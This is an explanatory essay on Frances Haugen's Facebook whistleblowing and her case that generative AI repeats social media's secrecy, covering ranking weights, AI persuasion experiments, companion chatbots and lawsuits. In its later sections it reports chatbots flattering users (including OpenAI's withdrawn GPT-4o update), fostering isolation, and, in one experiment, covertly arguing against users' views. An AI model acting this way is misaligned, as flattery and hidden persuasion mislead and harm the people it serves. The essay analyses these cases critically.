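# Frances Haugen on generative AI and the lessons of social media's secrecy

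## Who is Frances Haugen, and what did Facebook's documents show?

Frances Haugen is an American data scientist and former Facebook product manager who became a whistleblower in 2021. She copied tens of thousands of pages of the company's internal documents and gave them to Congress, the Wall Street Journal and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what listed companies tell investors. The Journal's series on the documents, the Facebook Files, covered harms that Facebook's researchers had found and its executives had played down. Her main complaint since then has been that people outside a company cannot see how its system works or what effects it has. Since 2023 she has argued that generative AI repeats this pattern.

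Haugen had spent most of her career working on the kind of software she later condemned. She studied electrical and computer engineering at Olin College and has an MBA from Harvard. From 2006 she worked at Google, Yelp and Pinterest, largely on search and recommendation systems, which determine what a user sees and in what order. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), her written testimony to the Senate, she said she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her had become radicalised online. She was lead product manager for civic misinformation, meaning false claims about elections and public life, and later moved to counter-espionage. At the hearing, transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), she said the counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. She said she gave up on reforming Facebook from the inside when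 the company dissolved its Civic Integrity group after the 2020 election.

Cadwalladr (2026) recounts in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* that Haugen photographed the documents one by one and gave them to Jeff Horwitz, a Journal reporter. She left Facebook in May 2021. Her lawyers then filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, which CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* summarises. They made the narrow legal argument that Facebook had lied to its investors and withheld material facts from them, which a listed company may not do. The Journal began publishing in September, Haugen revealed her name on *60 Minutes* on 3 October, and she testified two days later. Later that month, other news organisations published stories from the same documents, which Duffy, in *CEO Mark Zuckerberg responds to the massive Facebook document dump*, also put at tens of thousands of pages. Facebook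 renamed itself Meta the same month.

### How the 2018 ranking change worked

Facebook's News Feed is a personalised scroll of posts from friends, groups and pages. A user has far more posts waiting than she will ever read, so software ranks them. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how much engagement an algorithm predicts they will get, meaning activity such as likes, comments, shares and time spent. For each post, the algorithm estimates how likely people are to like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the post with the highest total at the top.

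Most of the trouble came from the weights that Facebook's feed ranking gave to different kinds of interaction. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and Facebook's analysts never really worked out why. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour exchanges between friends and family over the passive viewing of videos and news. He said the change was for users' well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from the company's memos and training videos that it also made the change because it feared users would eventually drift away.

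The new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff put the first version together in little more than a month, drawing on experiments and a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries. Reshares earned points even though many of those surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared.

A like was worth one point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth thirty, and a comment counted as significant once it had about five different words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the people were: 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group, 0.3 if they were strangers.

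In a hypothetical example, one post is a photograph of a new baby and another attacks a political party. Both reach the same number of friends, and interactions between friends count in full.

| Interaction | Points each | Baby photograph | Political attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 (200 points) | 40 (40 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 (50 points) | 30 (150 points) |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 2 (10 points) | 10 (50 points) |
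| Significant comments | 30 | 4 (120 points) | 20 (600 points) |
| Total | | 380 points | 840 points |

Five times as many people liked the baby post, but the attack scores more than twice as high. If every interaction counted for one point, the baby post would win by 216 to 100. Comments make the difference, and the attack would still win by 390 to 380 with only five of them. A comment calling the author an idiot counts for as much as one wishing the family well, provided it is long enough. The relationship multiplier can lower the attack's score. If the people quarrelling were all strangers, the attack would score 252 and lose, but if they were all members of one group, it would score 420 and win. This example uses Facebook's own weights but is a simplification, because the live system used predictions and many other signals.

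Another component, "downstream MSI", gave a post extra credit for the comments and shares it would probably get as it passed along a chain of reshares, often to people who had never followed its author.

Publishers noticed the effects within months. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that the site's most divisive material was going viral while its self-care and animal stories struggled. One list, of things that white people supposedly say, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic and so had an interest in complaining, but a Facebook researcher who checked that November found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed. In 2019 a Polish party's social media team told the company that the change had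 led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. That figure is the party's own estimate and is weaker evidence than the click data, which show only a correlation. Still, the complaints came from several countries and were consistent with the expected effect of the weights.

Facebook's data scientists proposed remedies, including removing the downstream boost. After early tests reduced the spread of false content, the company removed the boost for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then took a wider version of the change to Zuckerberg. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Haugen told the senators that staff bonuses depended on MSI and that this might explain the decision, but stressed that she and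 Horwitz were guessing. Later in 2020 Facebook planned to cut the value of the angry emoji to zero.

According to Haugen, Facebook's usual answer to worries about ranking was that automated filters would catch harmful posts. Her SEC complaints quote an internal study which estimated that Facebook acted on about 2 per cent of hate speech and was unlikely to exceed 10 to 20 per cent in the short to medium term. Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity, responded that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen to 0.05 per cent. Both figures can be true, because prevalence is the share of viewed content that is hate speech, while the internal figure is the share of hate speech that Facebook acted on. Facebook had published the prevalence figure, which was the more flattering of the two.

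### Teenagers, Instagram and the senators' question

The same thing happened, with more at stake, over Instagram, which Facebook owns. At a House hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg answered a question about children's mental health by saying that, in the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with others could have benefits. On 4 August, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn followed up in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2021), asking whether the company's own studies had ever shown that its products could have "a negative effect" on the mental health of children and teenagers.

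Facebook replied on 17 August with six pages that included none of its own studies. Two years later, Senator Dick Durbin's office published a letter quoting both the question and the answer in *Durbin, Blumenthal, Bipartisan Group of Senators Demand Documents from Mark Zuckerberg* (2023). The question was not about screen time, but the company answered that it was "not aware of a consensus" on how much screen time is too much.

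By then Facebook had been studying young Instagram users for about three years. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described focus groups, diary studies and surveys, some covering tens of thousands of people. Staff wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In March 2020 they reported that 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Top executives had reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. Facebook told the senators that it kept such work confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff.

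Facebook's head of research replied to the Journal in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). He pointed out that the "one in three" figure covered only girls who had already reported body-image problems, and that 22 per cent of them said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 per cent said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some findings were based on 40 teenagers, and none measured cause and effect.

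Raychoudhury has a good case on the numbers, and anyone who applies "one in three" to all teenage girls is wrong. But the argument fails as a defence of the August letter. The senators had asked whether the research ever found a negative effect, and an honest reply would have been yes, with caveats, because about a third of girls with body-image problems reported one. Facebook supplied the caveats in late September, after the Journal had quoted the slides.

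Outside scientists had learned no more from Facebook than the senators had. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University who believes that social media harms teenagers, visited Facebook's headquarters in January 2020 for a briefing on Instagram's work against bullying. He said nobody suggested to him that the company had research showing a problem. Facebook's executives often cited in public studies led by Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, which found little correlation between social media use and depression. Przybylski also wanted the companies' data. He told Wells and colleagues that people talk about Instagram as if it were a drug, "but we can't study the active ingredient".

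### Facebook's reply

Zuckerberg disputed this whole account on an earnings call on 25 October 2021, describing "a coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents" (Vanian, 2021, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*). He was partly right, since Haugen chose what to photograph and reporters chose what to print. But Facebook held the complete set and could publish any context it thought was missing, as it had done with two of the Instagram presentations.

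Facebook's other defence concerned polarisation. Days before Haugen testified, Nick Clegg, then vice president of policy and public affairs, wrote to employees that the evidence did not support the idea that social media is "the primary cause of polarization" (quoted in Fortune, 2021). He added that political polarisation in the United States had been rising for several decades before social media existed. A Facebook spokeswoman, Lena Pietsch, told *60 Minutes* that polarisation was falling in some countries where Facebook use had grown.

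These are fair points against blaming Facebook for the whole trend. But the fact that the trend began decades earlier does not refute the smaller claim made by the company's own data scientists, that the 2018 weights rewarded publishers and parties for being nastier. Researchers later ran experiments on the separate question of how far a feed changes its readers' politics.

Haugen told the senators that she did not think Facebook had ever set out to build a destructive platform. She described a company in which "the metrics make the decision" and growth teams regularly undid the safety teams' work. She thought this was dangerous because nobody outside the company could check what it was doing. She compared Facebook's regulators to a transport department that can watch cars drive down the highway but can never crash-test one.

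Haugen's 2021 remedies, which concerned only social media, involve disclosure, audits and independent research access. Disclosure means that a company publishes specified facts about its product, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. An audit is an examination of a company's system or claims by a body the company does not control. Independent research access means that outside researchers can obtain company data, or test a system, on questions they choose. In her written statement, Haugen called access to data for research "not directed by Facebook" a critical starting point for regulation. She may have wanted more than voluntary disclosure because it lets a company choose its own measure, as Facebook did with Rosen's hate speech figure.

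She has campaigned on this ever since. She gave evidence to British parliamentarians shortly after her Senate appearance and has continued to advise legislators. She also founded a nonprofit, Beyond the Screen, to push for safer and more accountable social media, and published a memoir, *The Power of One*, in 2023. She was a consultant on Aaron Sorkin's film *The Social Reckoning*, released in October 2026, which dramatised the leak. In *Facebook whistleblower*, an interview with Connor that month, she again declined to call Zuckerberg evil. She said societies had taken 150 years to work out how to govern new physical products, which outsiders can test; any environmentalist can scrape the paint off a mug and check it for lead. Meta, she said, was the first company to bring an intangible, personalised product to that scale.

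## Why does she expect generative AI to repeat what happened with social media?

Haugen has mostly talked about AI in passing, in interviews and speeches about social media, and she applies to it the reasoning she worked out for Facebook. Generative AI covers systems that produce text, images or sound on request, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Her remarks from 2023 to 2026 add up to an argument with four premises, though she has never laid it out this way:

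1. Outsiders can test a physical product without asking its maker.
2. They cannot do the same with an intangible, personalised product that runs in a company's data centre.
3. A few insiders therefore understand a system that affects millions of people.
4. If the company has a profit motive and nobody outside can correct it, the gap between its public claims and reality will grow.

Generative AI is a product of this kind, so she expects it to go the way of social media.

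Haugen was speaking of Meta when she compared cars and mugs with software for Connor in 2026, but she had used the comparison for years. In 2023 she told Sullivan on the technology podcast *Debugger* that people can buy a car and crash it, or buy an iPhone on the day it comes out, take it apart and post a video showing whether the chips match the advertising. She thought this was why so few whistleblowers come from Apple, which has "very little incentive to lie".

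Testing also supports people who can act on the results. Haugen had studied Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* led to American car safety laws. She told Sullivan that Nader succeeded quickly because perhaps 100,000 automotive engineers already knew that seat belts saved lives. Insurers paid for crash research because they did not want to cover accidents that were the manufacturer's fault. Injury lawyers looked for defects, and university laboratories trained the engineers that all the others hired. Social media had no comparable network of experts. Outsiders could look for correlations between Instagram use and depression, but only the company could run the experiments that would show cause. She added that large language models would need "very similar conversations".

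She made the point about insiders in October 2023, at the National Press Club of Australia's *Protecting Whistleblowers and Press Freedom in the Digital Era*. AI seems to have been a small part of her speech, as Wong's news agency report, *Government urged to act on secrecy and misinformation*, covered only her remarks on regulating social media. The AI remarks come secondhand from Seniors Discount Club's *Unsettling revelations from whistleblower Frances Haugen*, which quotes her warning of an "era of opacity". She said that with systems that run in data centres, a "very small number of people can have civilisation-impacting levels of power". Her example was again Facebook, where few people understand the algorithms that shape everyone's news.

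That same month she told a conference in Iowa that opaque companies face "a constant temptation" to let their story drift from the truth, as The Gazette's *Facebook whistleblower, Iowa City native calls on Congress* (2023) reports. Facebook's evasive letter to the senators in August 2021 is a good example. She then turned to AI and said that society had got transparency and incentives wrong with social media. AI investors and customers were rewarding whoever moved fastest, so developers had little reason to slow down for safety. This strengthens the fourth premise, because a company in a race has more to lose by admitting a fault than one with a secure lead.

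### How her emphasis moved

In June 2023 Haugen was mainly worried about what AI would do to social media. She told Matsakis, in *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen on what social media companies are still hiding*, that it would "pour gasoline on the worst problems of social platforms". It would let people run information operations (covert, organised efforts to influence opinion) with fake accounts that looked like real people. She wanted the platforms to prepare by designing for safety. She also called language models opaque systems in their own right in the Debugger interview, which dates from about the same time, so she held both views from early on.

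In August 2024, ten weeks before the American presidential election, she was still warning about influence operations. She said in Security Boulevard's *Facebook Whistleblower Fears Election Abuse* (2024) that the problem was AI making it possible to run "really efficient influence operations", not anyone's "whacky uncle" with strange ideas. That year she also discussed comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, and their limits, in *Getting Under the Hood of Social Media with Frances Haugen*, an episode of the Australian podcast Tech Mirror. In June 2026 she told Pascual, in *Frances Haugen* (2026), that the next big legal battle would be over the AI friends that children talk to. Her concern had widened from propagandists who use AI to deceive strangers to include AI companies and their own customers.

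### How persuasive is AI?

Her warnings about influence operations assume that an AI posing as a person can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

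The AI beat every group of human debaters, even though the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
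| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

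The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

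This complicates Haugen's 2023 prediction about fake people. An account meant to pass for an ordinary person cannot send 300 words in under a second, so it would lose most of the AI's advantage over the experts. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and its operator could hold thousands of such conversations at once. Her later word, "efficient", fits these results better than the idea that AI persuasion is irresistible.

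The effects also faded. When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on charitable giving after about four and a half months.

The targets of real propaganda also haven't agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on a certain economic policy whenever it came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034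 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

The eight-week experiment is the better guide to what would happen if a company secretly biased its own assistant, and its result is reassuring. A one-point effect could still matter in a close vote if the assistant had hundreds of millions of users, but a campaign would get far more from a single conversation that people agreed to have. Neither experiment reproduced the crowd of invented people on a social platform that Haugen described to Matsakis. Such a crowd might work by making an opinion look common, without winning any one-to-one arguments.

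There is little evidence of AI persuasion from outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no sign of them. Simon (2026), who studies AI's social effects at Oxford, also thinks that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. This weakens the more alarming forecasts, but it would weaken them more if outsiders could look properly. Covert operations try to stay hidden, and the platforms hold the account data that could expose them, so Haugen's claim about influence is hard to test partly because of the secrecy she complains of. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders had used to follow public posts, and Haugen cited the closure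 as one of her worries.

### Can outsiders test a chatbot?

These experiments also count against her second premise, because outsiders ran them on commercial AI models. Hackenburg and colleagues used systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models, including some from the same four companies, in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. It found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Outsiders could not have ranked the feeds of Facebook, Twitter and TikTok in this way.

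A chatbot is easier to test than a feed because the tester controls the input. Someone studying Facebook's News Feed in 2018 could open an account, but she would see only her own feed and could not rerun it with one post changed. With a chatbot, she can ask the same question a thousand times, then change one word and count how the answers differ. AI laboratories also publish system cards, which report a new model's tests and risks. Meta released 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram in June 2023, including one for the Facebook Feed, but they described how the ranking systems work and did not report tests and risks. Some AI developers also release the model itself, so anyone can download, run and examine it.

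So Haugen's premise is wrong if it means that nobody outside can examine how a chatbot behaves, but it holds up much better for the effects on users. A tester with a new account learns how the product answers a stranger, but not what it says to a lonely fifteen-year-old after six months of nightly conversations, when it may be drawing on a memory of everything he has told it. She also can't tell how many such users there are or whether they are getting worse. The company has the conversations and the usage figures. Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot and recruit people to use it for eight weeks, whereas an AI company could run a similar experiment on its customers without telling anyone. Outsiders also need the company's permission to test a model that it uses internally but has not released. Companies write their own system cards, too. Haugen complained to Matsakis that companies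 "get to choose what to report" in the platforms' transparency reports, and the same is true of system cards wherever the law does not fix their contents.

Her third premise fits AI less well than it fits Facebook. Facebook's engineers had set the value of a long comment at thirty points and could change it. A language model's opinions and habits emerge from training on enormous amounts of text and feedback rather than being set directly, and its builders cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer. AI companies know far more than the public about what their products do, but they understand them less well than Facebook understood its ranking formula. Opening an AI company's files would therefore settle fewer questions about AI than Haugen's documents settled about the feed.

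The part of the premise about power still holds. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could bias public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

### Meredith Whittaker's different diagnosis

In October 2023 Haugen took part in a Washington Post event with Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. Whittaker blamed the companies' need to keep growing and looked to organised labour to resist it. She had held this view for years. AI Now Institute's *Is Ethical A.I. Even Possible?* reports that, while still a Google employee, she told a conference that change was slow because capitalism kept driving these companies towards greater profits. Buteau's *Lessons from Meredith Whittaker* says she was a central organiser of the 2018 Google Walkout, a staff protest.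 In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she described AI as statistical systems trained on data that companies had gathered through surveillance. On this view, AI continues the same business, so it can be expected to cause the same kind of harm.

Haugen and Whittaker disagree about what would happen if the public could see everything. Haugen thinks exposure changes what is profitable for a company. She told Sullivan that safety staff are only a cost to the company until the harm becomes public and regulators can fine the company, which makes the staff's jobs easier. Whittaker's account implies that a company under pressure to grow will put up with the embarrassment and carry on.

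Facebook's history gives each of them some support. Zuckerberg had his own staff's evidence about the 2018 ranking change and still would not accept a material loss of engagement to fix it, so knowledge inside the company was not enough. But Haugen's argument is about customers, investors and legislators, who did not have that evidence. The Iowa speech supports her argument less. By the time Elon Musk bought Twitter, the public knew a great deal about what safety teams were for. Yet she said that, although safety work had improved after her leak, Musk fired half the company and "there weren't any real consequences".

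Haugen does not think transparency is enough, since she named incentives as the other great mistake. In Iowa she suggested that the largest American companies should refuse to buy AI from developers without published safety plans. That approach relies on customers, while Whittaker would rely on workers. Haugen has since moved closer to Whittaker. In WKNO's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), she too put her hopes for reining in AI on employees, though as individuals who disclose information and not as a union that can stop work.

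## Are chatbots built to hold attention as social feeds were?

Haugen thinks AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants, are built to hold attention as social feeds were. She said so in *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents* (Pascual, 2026), an interview that El País ran in Spanish on 31 May 2026 and in English a week later. Asked whether AI would provoke the kind of public reaction that social media had, she replied that teenagers now commonly have AI friends, and that these friends are enablers and sycophants, "designed to keep you on that system and isolated". Companies' own statements support much of what she says about attention, but there is less evidence on isolation, and it is newer.

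### Two hours a day

Haugen's only statistic was that Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented or famous characters, brags that its median user spends two hours a day there. The figure did come from the company and one of its investors, but it was a mean rather than a median, and it was three years old. Wang (2023), an investor who was joining the company's board, wrote in *Investing in Character.AI* that millions of users spent two hours a day there "on average". Quartz got the same average from the company for August 2023. According to OMR's *Millions in revenue with chatbots*, the average visit lasted 29 minutes, and the figure rose above two hours only for users who had sent at least one message, a condition that is usually left out.

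A few very heavy users can raise the mean above the median. If eight people out of ten chat for half an hour a day and the other two chat for eight hours, the mean is two hours and the median is half an hour. Haugen's version implies that half of all users spend two hours or more with their characters, and nothing the company published shows that.

Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, later said that average use was 80 minutes a day. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compared this with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram, so Haugen's comparison with social media still holds with the corrected figure. Outside estimates vary too widely to be much help. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated almost two and a half hours a day, while FoxData's *Character.AI Enters AI Microdrama Market* gave eight or nine minutes in April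 2026. Some of that gap may be due to timing, but only the company has the records needed to explain it, which is an example of the opacity Haugen complains about.

General-purpose assistants seem to hold teenagers for much less time than Instagram's 70 minutes a day. OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 per cent of them use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But OpenAI chose what to measure, and an average is little guide to the heaviest users, the people Haugen worries about.

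### How approval turns into flattery

A feed selects from posts that other people have written, so it can show the dull ones less but can't rewrite them. A chatbot writes each reply for one reader, so it can give her exactly the reassurance she was looking for, and it never runs out of new replies.

A chatbot's tendency to reassure users can come from its training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using feedback. Often, people compare two answers to the same question, a second program learns to predict which answer people prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the program scores highly. Suppose a user writes that she has stopped speaking to her sister after a row. One answer praises her for protecting herself, and the other asks what her sister might say. If most people prefer the praise, training makes the chatbot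 more likely to give praise in similar conversations. The result is sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users even when doing so is inaccurate or bad for them.

OpenAI ran into this on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it applauding terrible ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. The update had passed the company's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and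 released the update anyway.

Like Facebook with its 2018 ranking change, OpenAI rewarded a measurable sign of approval and got behaviour it said it had not wanted. But Facebook kept its weights for years after its own staff objected, whereas OpenAI reversed its change in days. Anyone could see the flattery by typing a question, and users did much of the detecting. They could not have found the cause, which became public because OpenAI chose to explain it.

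Chatbots continued to flatter users after that update was withdrawn. *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that chatbots often sided with users even when other people judged those users to be in the wrong. This is a commercial problem because people like the flattery. In a 2026 working paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues offered participants a choice of AI response styles. Most chose the sycophantic one, which made them feel understood, though they did not think its advice was better.

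Companion chatbots add a persistent character and a memory. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, contrasts them with a general assistant, whose session ends once the user has an answer. A person who has spent months telling a character about her family would have to start again with a rival, much as someone leaving Facebook would have to leave her friends behind. Wang presented this as a selling point. She praised Character.AI for a conversational empathy that "captures and holds the consumer's attention", and described a loop in which users' conversations went back into the model and improved it. An investor's announcement is advertising and may exaggerate what the engineers had built, but this one describes the product's purpose almost word for word as Haugen does.

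### Who pays for a long conversation?

Social feeds and chatbots differ most in what an extra hour of use is worth to the company. Showing someone another hour of posts costs Facebook very little, and each advert in that hour brings in money. A chatbot company has to pay for the computing behind every reply. A subscriber to Character.AI's $9.99 monthly plan paid the same for ten minutes of use as for a hundred hours, but the hundred hours cost the company far more. Under this model, the most profitable subscriber is one who pays every month and hardly ever logs in.

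A companion chatbot can cost far more to run than it earns. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while taking in a little over $5.3 million a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That spending didn't include staff or lawyers. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October, and the Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) said that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. One failure is too little evidence for the lesson about the whole industry that Koebler (2026) draws in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, particularly as Google had recruited Character.AI's founders in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024 and the company had since shut out its youngest users. Companion apps as a group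 were growing fast, with mobile revenue of $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure three years earlier, according to PYMNTS.

Haugen's analogy is weakest where a company sells flat subscriptions, because longer use brings in no extra revenue. The company still gains if users grow attached to its chatbot and keep paying. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less warm successor in August 2025, so many users protested that the company gave paying customers the old model back within days. Businesses that build on AI models usually pay by the amount of text processed, so long conversations earn the model's developer more money, but these customers see the bill and have good reason to keep it down.

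Advertising makes the chatbot business more like that of social media, and by late 2026 it had reached some mainstream chatbots but not others. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. Anthropic promised that month to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of adverts. Since December 2025 Meta has used what people tell its AI assistant to choose which adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram, so it can earn money from a conversation that contains no adverts. Character.AI sold both subscriptions and advertising, according to the investment research site Sacra.

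OpenAI said that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it did not optimise for time spent. Zuckerberg gave a similar assurance about time spent when he announced Facebook's 2018 ranking change. OpenAI's promise may well be sincere, but outsiders would find it hard to check. Adverts also give the company a new reason to break it, because long conversations used to only cost it money and can now bring in revenue.

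### Do AI companions isolate people?

A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether using AI as a friend makes young people lonelier. If it found that those who use AI this way are lonelier than those who do not, the result would fit Haugen's account and the reverse equally well, since lonely people have more reason to look for a friend in a chatbot. Something else, such as moving to a new city or being bullied, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

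Experiments are better at showing cause. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five, with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. One lasted three weeks and used a sample matched to the American census. Sycophantic AI immediately gave participants the kind of emotional support they usually associate with close friends and family. After three weeks, they were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their offline social lives.

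This is the best support so far for the isolation half of Haugen's claim. It also suggests that an endlessly agreeable listener may make ordinary friends seem disappointing, a mechanism she did not mention. But participants reported their own feelings and intentions, and three weeks is too short to show whether anybody lost a friend. The sample represented Americans in general, whereas Haugen was talking about 14-year-olds. The experiments also tested an effect of sycophancy, so they can't show that any company set out to isolate its customers.

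Anand has argued that the effect could be the opposite. PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With 'AI Friends'* reports him saying in August 2025 that AI friends "will not be a replacement for your real friends" and that people could use what they learned from them in real conversations. That may be true for a shy person rehearsing a difficult talk, but a character that always takes the user's side seems a poor practice partner, and the three-week result is evidence against his view.

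There is almost no evidence on younger children, although they already use the products. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that more than a third of nine-year-olds had tried one. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Trying a chatbot may only mean asking it about dinosaurs, so the figure measures exposure, not whether children treat chatbots as friends.

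### Why the lawsuits came sooner

Haugen told Pascual that the courts had responded to AI much faster than to social media. She said OpenAI was facing wrongful-death suits within three years of releasing ChatGPT, while Instagram went close to 15 years without serious legal consequences. She is right that the courts became involved sooner with AI, but she compares when OpenAI was sued with when Meta lost in court. Instagram launched in October 2010 and families were suing Meta over children's deaths by January 2022, so the time from launch to such suits was roughly eleven years for Instagram and two or three for ChatGPT.

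Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, brought the first prominent chatbot case. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI character. She sued that October, two years after the service opened. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case, along with suits by families in other states, without a trial to determine who was responsible.

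Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. OpenAI denied that its product had caused his death, saying that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. The claims in these suits are allegations, and it is hard to prove that a conversation caused a suicide when the person was already in distress.

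The suits came quickly partly because chatbots are a poor fit for Section 230, a 1996 American law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Social media companies relied on it for years, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. Families also often have the whole conversation on their child's phone, whereas a parent suing Instagram has to reconstruct what the feed showed. And they could turn to lawyers who already sued social media companies, such as the Social Media Victims Law Center, which was founded in 2021 and helped bring Garcia's case. Haugen had said that social media lacked the network of lawyers and experts that made cars safer, but one had formed in response to social media by the time families sued AI companies.

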